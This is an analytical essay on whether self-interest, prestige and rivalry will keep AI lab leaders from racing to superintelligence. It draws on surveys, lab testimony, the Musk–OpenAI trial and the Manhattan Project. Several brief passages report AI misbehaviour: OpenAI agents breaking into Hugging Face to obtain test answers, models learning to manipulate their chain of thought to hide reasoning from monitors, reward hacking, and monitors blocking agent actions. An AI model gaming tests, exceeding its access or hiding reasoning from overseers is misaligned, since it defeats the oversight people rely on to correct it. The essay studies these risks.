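None of this seems to have slowed progress by the end of November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Its staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

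Claude had led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and had some part in more than 90 per cent, according to company figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in the period studied, or more than 20,000 decisions.

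Independent measures of released models also show no slowdown. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, had already found that the top score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later. In November 2026, METR calculated from OpenAI's records that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025.

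Six weeks is a small delay at the current rate of progress. Even if it had stopped all of Anthropic's progress, METR's central estimate implies that the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a full year at the old rate. The delay probably had a smaller effect than that, because it postponed only one training run and other research continued.

The voluntary 14-day wait is smaller still. Häggström had earlier compared the labs to a car doing 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 85, and supposed that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, whereas Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two. Under the proposed law, six waits of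 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which could give him roughly what he wanted. Even these totals are upper limits, since researchers can keep improving capabilities with older models while they wait.

### Disagreement about what to limit

A shared limit on speed also requires a shared way to measure progress. In November Pachocki proposed that each lab adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. The labs would adopt the limits individually, which may make the plan legally easier than a joint agreement.

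On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. Labs measure loss before reinforcement learning, which can then add a great deal of capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his figures for four older OpenAI models:

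| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. He preferred a mix of measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a new model is used to build the next one.

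Kaplan's objections are reasonable, and Pachocki had conceded that loss is hard to compare between labs. But the exchange shows that nearly three months after endorsing pacing, the two companies were still discussing what to measure and were far from a limit that either could check. Capability is also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

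### Sincere, strategic or too early to tell

One reading of this record is that the labs sincerely want to slow down but fear falling behind if they do it alone. This explains why Anthropic would wait 14 days alone but 60 to 90 under a law that also delayed its rivals. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic expected its figures to change if the labs coordinated. Amodei also wrote in an October post on X that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back an earlier Mythos model from February to June.

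The labs may have more room to slow down than they suggest. The usual argument that China would overtake a slower America depends partly on how much Chinese labs learn from American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs so closely. If American labs released their models later, Chinese labs would have less to copy. In that case, the main obstacle to slowing down is competition among the American labs, which a single government could restrain.

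One interpretation is that the warnings serve the companies' commercial interests. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* presents safety rules as a way to keep out competitors, especially developers of open models. Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside Anthropic can check when it had planned to start training, and that every product due before its November share sale arrived on time. Anthropic's shares rose 7 or 8 per cent on the morning it announced the delay, but an index provider was adding them to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

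Some of Amodei's proposals fit this reading badly. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules than any federal law, and companies that obey the new rules to remain liable for the harm they do. A company that wanted protection from competition and lawsuits would probably ask for the opposite. Anthropic also disclosed the training delay as a risk to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have had legal consequences. In Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Semafor's technology editor judged that Amodei and Clark were not faking their concern.

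A company can also sincerely want a slowdown and benefit commercially from it. A legally required delay that applied equally to every American lab would leave their competitive ranking roughly unchanged, so a company's support for one reveals little about its motives. Steps that rivals haven't matched are better evidence, and those amount to a few weeks of delay and some withheld releases.

It may also be too early to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI had probably done much of the work on their autumn models before September, and the training run that Anthropic postponed will not produce a model until 2027. A clearer test will come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether it is satisfied with its safety work. But the labs could have delayed releases immediately, and Anthropic announced its hold on general releases only after Fable 5.2 was on sale.

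The reading that the labs are sincere but trapped explains the most, although it doesn't explain why they slowed so little when they had room to try. Fear of loss changed their plans by only weeks, or for individual models, and did not make any of them stop. Their leaders say they would stop if the danger were clear enough. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Both companies are promising what LeCun predicted, but the promises bind a lab only once its leaders believe the danger is real. Thezvi found no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how he would find out if he were wrong.

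## What builders believe about the danger

The value of Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to stop depends on how dangerous their leaders think the work is. Evidence about builders' beliefs comes from surveys of AI researchers, numerical estimates lab leaders have given in interviews, and statements by lab staff.

### Surveys of researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. Each respondent answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

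| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The question in the third row is the closest to the catastrophe in the self-interest argument, but the group that answered it gave a median twice as high as the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general. This is strange, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. A builder's stated 5 or 10 per cent may therefore depend partly on the wording of the question.

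Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the survey's questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, responds to a related charge that worried researchers were more eager to answer. She points out that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. That is a good answer about who responded, but it doesn't address Dietterich's complaint about the wording.

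The respondents also underestimated the speed of progress. Together they expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a proof of one in September 2026, less than three years after the survey.

Speed matters to the estimate of danger, as a newer survey shows. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered questions in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these probabilities:

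| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A lab that aims to build superintelligence is trying to bring about at least the rapid scenario, so its leaders should compare their own beliefs with the second row. But these figures include deaths from people misusing AI, and loss of control is only part of the danger they measure.

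Results also vary widely with the choice of respondents. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of a sample of mostly junior AI professionals gave more than a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes, while only 38 per cent of the researchers in the 2023 survey had given 10 per cent or more on a similar question. People who choose to attend an event or answer a forecasting survey about AI are probably more worried than their colleagues. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, so some low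 estimates may come from people who haven't considered the arguments.

### Testimony from inside the labs

Nobody seems to have published a survey of a random sample of staff at the frontier labs. The petition for pacing includes only people who chose to sign, and it doesn't record their probability estimates. The best evidence about the labs is therefore what individuals have said.

Pachocki gave the most detailed account of why an insider might worry in *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he doubted that any lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He explained that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, so they have to test models and watch them. OpenAI relies mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but he reported that this was becoming less reliable. Models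 have learned to manipulate their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out. Some of the reasoning also now mixes with messages that OpenAI has to supervise in training, and that supervision may teach models to hide things.

If Pachocki is right, the labs could find it harder to recognise the danger just as it grows. He didn't give a probability of catastrophe, though, and his company was still developing more powerful AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra on 28 August, nine days before the essay appeared.

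Two days after the essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers used milder language in the press than in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak out.

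Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger did think the risk from current models was low (TechSpot, 2026).

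These are strong statements, but "could" is compatible with almost any probability, and only Hubinger gave a number. All three had worked at Anthropic, which has long attracted people who worry about AI. Coxon thought that many staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so his claim about "the people building AI" was probably too broad. Marks's remark about seniority is an impression, but it would matter a great deal if true, because senior staff have the most power to stop.

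### Numbers from lab leaders

People in the field call their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". Most of the estimates below come from two Axios articles, *Amodei on AI* (2025) and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Lila Ibrahim gave hers to Fortune (2026).

| Person | Position | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
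| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | Up to 20% | "Doom", not further defined |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google | "Pretty high", but optimistic | The underlying risk |
| Lila Ibrahim | Chief AI readiness officer, Google DeepMind | "Not zero" | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | Human extinction |
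| Yann LeCun | Founder, AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" |

These figures cover such different outcomes that averaging them would be meaningless. Amodei's 25 per cent might include disasters that he would survive, while Hubinger's figure covers only human extinction. Hinton called such estimates wild guesses based on a "gut feeling".

Even if these numbers are taken literally, a selfish builder who cared mainly about living longer might rationally accept risks of this size. The numbers also fit Nielsen's view that developers who keep building do not expect to die, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent thinks survival is nine times as likely.

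### The case for a very low risk

Others share LeCun's doubts. The AI researcher Gary Marcus considers cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. In the same article, Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop" and said he expected markets and cooperation with government to reduce the harm. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time.

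Grace herself made the most careful arguments on this side in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where she looked for gaps in the reasoning that leads from superhuman AI to disaster. That reasoning assumes AI systems will pursue goals single-mindedly, but customers may prefer systems that carry out a role predictably, much as employers prefer staff who follow the rules. It also assumes that a small error in an AI's values would be fatal. Grace pointed out that people's values differ too, and that image generators learned what faces look like without missing essential features such as the nose. An AI with only short-term goals, such as winning a timed chess game, would have little reason to seize resources for the distant future.

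Events since 2022 have weakened some of these points. Labs now sell agents that pursue goals over long tasks, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, a very short-term goal. Breaking into a company is still far from taking over the world, so the argument about short-term goals may hold for the worst outcomes. The comparison with faces is harder to assess, because image generators produce faces like the ones they trained on, whereas Pachocki worries about models in situations unlike any in their training.

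A developer who finds Grace's arguments convincing has no selfish reason to stop, because they don't expect a catastrophe. If they are wrong, they will recognize the danger too late to prevent it.

### One optimist can be enough

Suppose that ten developers could each build a system that would do more harm than good. They all want what is best, and none has an incentive to rush. Each studies the evidence carefully and independently but has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the project is worthwhile. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. That leaves about a 65 per cent chance that at least one builds the system, which the others can't undo.

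The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises whenever several people can each take an action that affects everyone, because the most optimistic person determines whether it happens, and that person is likely to be too optimistic. In the example, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is 27 per cent with three developers and 88 per cent with twenty, even though the average developer is equally careful in each case.

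Under the unilateralist's curse, an honest mistake is enough to make a developer build, whereas in the race models developers build because they expect rivals to. The curse applies equally to selfish developers, since any of them might wrongly judge that they would benefit from the project.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position give weight to each other's judgement instead of acting on their own. If the ten developers went ahead only when at least six approved, the chance of building the harmful system would fall from 65 per cent to about one in 7,000. Without a vote, each developer would have to reduce its chance of error from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent to lower the group's chance to 10 per cent.

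The 65 per cent chance applies if the developers' mistakes are independent. If they all relied on the same evidence and always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10 per cent, and a vote wouldn't help. Labs hire each other's staff and read the same research, so their chance is probably between the two. But they face the decision again with every new generation of models, and two independent rounds among ten developers carry the same 88 per cent risk as one round among twenty.

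If ten developers each judged independently whether to build superintelligence, at least one would almost certainly build it if it were beneficial, and probably even if it were harmful. The unilateralist's curse doesn't show that superintelligence would be harmful.

### Who chooses to build

The developers in the example differ only by chance. In reality, people choose whether to work on AI, and their choice depends on how dangerous they think it is. Among 100 people who could each start a lab, twenty might put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent, thirty at 5 per cent, thirty at 20 per cent and twenty at 50 per cent, an average of 17.7 per cent. If only those who put it below 10 per cent go ahead, the average among the builders is 3.4 per cent. A survey of the builders would then give a risk estimate about a fifth as high as a survey of all 100.

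Each resignation similarly makes the remaining staff slightly less worried on average, although nobody has changed their mind. Coxon left the industry altogether, and Jon Benton had left Anthropic shortly before him, complaining that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the same problem for whole companies, since a lab that stops leaves the frontier to "whoever is least worried about it".

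But fear of the technology also attracts some people to the labs. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a well-known argument that AI could cause human extinction, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's models. Coxon thought his colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes well and kept going because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

Employees who worry about the danger may be more likely to stay at a lab if they think it is unusually careful. Labs could therefore end up with staff who overestimate how much safer their employer is than other labs, even if they judge the overall danger correctly.

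### Staying despite the risk

None of these surveys shows why someone who expects a 10 or 20 per cent chance of catastrophe keeps working on AI. They measure how likely people think catastrophe is, but the decision to resign depends on how much resigning would change the risk. A safety researcher who puts the risk at 20 per cent, and thinks it would be 21 per cent without their work, has a good reason to stay. According to Nolan, Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Pachocki thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI systems.

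But fear of rivals can't be the whole explanation. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so that slowing down would not put anyone behind their rivals. About 35 per cent chose a slower speed, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one.

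The survey's respondents answered in 2023, when models were much weaker, and many lab employees have since asked for a way to slow down. Many of the respondents who wanted to go faster may have expected the benefits to outweigh the danger, since 68 per cent of all respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Others may have had reasons they were less willing to give in a survey, such as wanting to be the ones who build it.

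## Prestige, ego and the wish to be first

Few people would admit in a survey that they want to be the one who builds superintelligence, but they may be franker in private. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and left in 2018. In 2024 he sued, alleging that the others had betrayed its non-profit mission. The case made public some of the founders' private writing, in emails and in Brockman's journal.

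### The quarrel over control in 2017

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that AGI would cost billions of dollars, and they began negotiating a for-profit company. Musk wanted 50 to 60 per cent of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, according to messages that OpenAI (2024) published. OpenAI also claims he told the others that he didn't care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

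On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he hated being a chief executive but wanted the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. Sutskever and Brockman shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" at DeepMind, but thought it foolish to respond by creating a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

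They had doubts about Altman too. His reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also criticised themselves for letting the hope of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions, which was why they hadn't challenged Musk's terms sooner. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough.

Fear of a dictator is compatible with self-interest, since a dictator could take everything a founder owns. Wanting a title that shows everyone who is in charge has little to do with survival or wealth. But the two motives are hard to separate in practice, because anyone who fears a rival's control has a respectable reason to seek control themselves.

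Brockman was more candid in his journal. In November 2017, after a meeting with Musk about raising money without him, he wrote that success would show "that we can outperform him even at something he's great at". The passage, printed in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), is the plainest statement of personal rivalry in the published record, though it is about fundraising, not AGI.

### What the trial added

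The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalled a "particularly hair-raising moment" when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control after he died, and Musk "said something like" maybe he should pass it to his children.

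Musk testified that he had sought a majority only at first and that it would have shrunk as the company grew, PBS reported. An email he sent on 13 September 2017 partly supports him. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly, and he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a 16-person board. Altman countered that Musk wouldn't sign a contract to that effect.

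Altman had ambitions of his own. According to Fortune (2026), he and Musk both wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Altman admitted on the stand to having thought about running for governor around 2017.

The nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether the founders had broken a charitable trust or unjustly enriched themselves, the questions Fortune (2026) had listed.

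Testimony like this is weak evidence of motive. Both men ran competing companies and had much to gain by making the other look power-hungry. They were recalling conversations from nine years earlier. Altman was a main witness to Musk's motives, and other witnesses attacked Altman's honesty. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written a memo to OpenAI's board describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Click2Houston (2026).

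Documents from the time are better evidence, but each side chose which parts to publish. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's journal to suggest that Brockman knew he was deceiving Musk. He had written that converting the non-profit to a for-profit company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI printed a longer extract and argued that Brockman had acted on that concern by refusing to make Musk a promise he might not keep. The longer extract also contains the line "the true answer is that we want him out", so it can be read as supporting either side.

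The most credible evidence is what people wrote against their own interest before there was a lawsuit. The best example is Sutskever and Brockman's admission that money had been driving them. They noticed this only after weeks of negotiating, so even an honest founder may misjudge their own motives.

### Aims that came before the money

The emails also contain evidence of humanitarian aims. In 2015, before OpenAI was worth anything, Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. He planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity. In "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their shares and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if Musk would keep working with them.

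Musk also declined an offer to invest in OpenAI's for-profit arm when it was set up in 2019. Altman testified that Musk "would no longer invest in any startups he didn't control", The American Bazaar reported. A simpler explanation is that Musk expected OpenAI to fail. A few months earlier, he had emailed that its chance of mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%".

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to go public that year is a more recent example of a lab delaying a financial gain. But OpenAI only postponed the proceeds, and it could still raise money privately. Altman also stood to gain from OpenAI's success through his other investments. He testified that he held a $600 million stake in the payments company Stripe, and he had invested in Reddit and the chip-maker Cerebras. All three companies had deals with OpenAI.

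These cases make it unlikely that greed explains everything the founders did, but they are much weaker evidence against ego. Someone who refuses shares because they come without control values control over the money, and a founder who cares more about a place in history than about a fortune would also give up money to get it.

### Alarm as a reason to start a lab

Concern about one lab has repeatedly led people to found another. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk already distrusted Google. He says its co-founder, Larry Page, had called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds. The fight to recruit Sutskever from Google for OpenAI is a big reason Musk and Page are no longer friends, according to Fortune (2023).

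OpenAI then became the lab that worried people. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020, partly over its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and he started xAI the same month. Sutskever helped remove Altman as chief executive that November and later regretted it. He left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no product before a safe superintelligence.

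Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) gives an account of Sutskever's reasons. Fortune (2025) summarised excerpts in which the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for funding that he could no longer control. One researcher counted him among those who "believe that building AGI will bring about a rapture". This is a colleague's description of his beliefs and deserves some caution, but if it is accurate, Sutskever expected a reward far greater than anything a company could pay him.

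Each founder could defensibly argue that if Google was going to build AGI anyway, a more careful competitor might improve the odds. But no existing lab stopped when a new one appeared, and in most of the race models an extra competitor makes everyone less careful. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and promised that OpenAI wouldn't destroy the world in a close race. He evidently saw the danger, and the company he helped build has since become one of the leaders in the race.

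Unlike Altman and Musk in 2015, the later founders could have joined a lab that already claimed to put safety first. Sutskever could have gone to Anthropic in 2024. His choice to found his own lab instead is consistent with ambition, but also with doubts about Anthropic. A list of labs leaves out alarmed people who did something else, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google and gave public warnings, and Jacob Coxon, who left the industry. The pattern is good evidence that alarm doesn't reliably keep people from building AI, but it doesn't show how often alarm turns people into founders.

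When Musk presented xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he asked whether AI would be bad or good for humanity and predicted that it would most likely be good. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025).

He expected a good outcome and was comparing seeing it with missing it, so the remark shows less willingness to gamble with everyone's lives than it seems to out of context. He didn't say that he would bring about a bad outcome in order to watch. Still, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that labs normally publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). That fits with not dwelling on the downside, although haste would also explain it.

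### The Manhattan Project

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb also feared what they were making. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton. They decided to continue work on the bomb while calculating the risk, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

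Such a fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen would react, Teller and two colleagues found that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. The limit of three in a million that Polborn attributes to Compton comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, denied that any such limit had existed, saying, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

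This example supports LeCun's side, because the builders saw a danger that would have killed them too and checked it before the first test. But the result was reassuring, so the case doesn't show whether they would have stopped if it hadn't been. The danger was also unusually easy to check, because the forces between nuclei were among the best-understood in physics, whereas AI researchers, by Pachocki's account, have no comparable theory of their models.

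By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, but the Manhattan Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined only because he feared a German bomb, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. The others tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

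*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons colleagues gave Rotblat for staying on the project. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people were a minority and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his departure couldn't prompt others to follow.

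The work continued after the rival gave up, which suggests that fear of the rival was not the only motive. But this evidence is imperfect, because the war with Japan was still going on and a new rival was already in view. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, had remarked over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat also gathered the reasons he reported from conversation and published them some 40 years later. And by 1945 the scientists no longer expected the bomb to kill its makers. Their conduct is evidence that curiosity and career can keep people at dangerous work after its original justification has gone, but it offers little evidence about whether they would have risked their own lives.

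Oppenheimer described the attraction of weapons work at the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance. He had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, fearing an arms race, but found it hard to object once a workable design appeared in 1951. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he testified, and people argue about what to do with it only afterwards. He thought the atomic bomb had gone the same way. He had little to gain personally from either design, so the attraction he described is hard to reduce to money or fear.

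### How each motive changes the choice

The founder described earlier hoped to live 1,000 years after building an obedient superintelligence and 900 years if a rival built one. If the rival is careful and would build it safely if the founder stood aside, then standing aside is worth 900 years, and the founder should build only if the risk from their own system is below 10 per cent.

We can convert other motives into years of life to see how far they move that cut-off. The conversion rates below are invented. The last column applies the formula from *Racing to the Precipice* to two founders with the same motives, one of them ahead by 0.1.

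| What the founder cares about | Own success | Rival's success | Catastrophe | Highest risk worth taking | Chance of disaster in a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long life only | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Also being first | 1,200 | 900 | 0 | 25% | 60% |
| Also the rival not winning | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 30% | 67% |
| Also being there to see it | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 20% | 50% |
| All of these | 1,200 | 700 | 500 | 71% | 86% |

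Brockman's wish to outperform Musk and the curiosity of Rotblat's colleagues belong in the second row. The fear of a DeepMind dictatorship belongs in the third. The view that digital minds would be worthy successors to people belongs in the fourth, as does Musk's remark about being alive to see the outcome, if he meant it.

Not wanting a rival to win raises the risk of death a founder will accept by more than an equally strong wish to be first, because a founder enjoys being first only if the system works, while even a catastrophe keeps the rival from winning. Together, three fairly modest motives lead a founder who would otherwise refuse a 15 per cent risk of death to accept a 70 per cent risk.

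Ego can also change what a founder believes without changing what they want. Suppose the true risk is 25 per cent, but a founder who thinks they are unusually careful puts it at 8 per cent. If they care only about living a long time, they build, because they expect 920 years from building and 900 from standing aside. The true expectation from building is 750 years.

Musk described this kind of error in December 2018, when he wrote that the "ego of Bezos" kept Jeff Bezos from seeing how far his rocket company had fallen behind SpaceX. He was comparing Bezos to OpenAI, which he had recently left, and he was mistaken about OpenAI himself, since the same email gave it no chance. Sutskever and Brockman saw another version of this error in AI researchers who dismissed safety because they didn't really believe they would build AGI.

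Whether ego overrides self-interest depends on how self-interest is defined. In the economist's broad sense, it means pursuing whatever a person values, so it includes the motives in the table. A founder who loves being first and accepts a 20 per cent risk gives up 100 expected years of life for something they value more. If self-interest means only survival and material gain, the same motives override it. Even then, the wish to be first is partly self-interested, because fame attracts staff and capital. In 2016 Musk wanted OpenAI to achieve something within nine months so that the best researchers would "sit up and take notice".

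A founder who underestimates the danger is still acting on self-interest in the ordinary sense. They want to live, so convincing evidence of the danger would be enough to stop them. A founder who loves being first will accept more risk, so the same evidence would stop them only if it showed that the risk was higher than even they would accept.

Wanting prestige doesn't always make a lab move faster, either. In the same January 2018 email, Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's "biggest tool" and thought keeping it required more work on safety. A lab that wants admiration has a reason to hold back if the people it wants to impress admire restraint.

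## Rivalry between states

Lab leaders often cite China as a reason they can't slow down. But a government has more power over the race than any lab, because it could order every lab in its country to stop. If the United States and China both decided that racing to superintelligence was against their interests, competition among their companies would matter much less. Self-interest could therefore deter states even where it fails to deter companies, provided that governments fear an uncontrolled superintelligence more than they fear each other.

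### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. The usual argument for such a programme is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States must get there before China. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a government that believes this and cares most about its own survival should be afraid to race.

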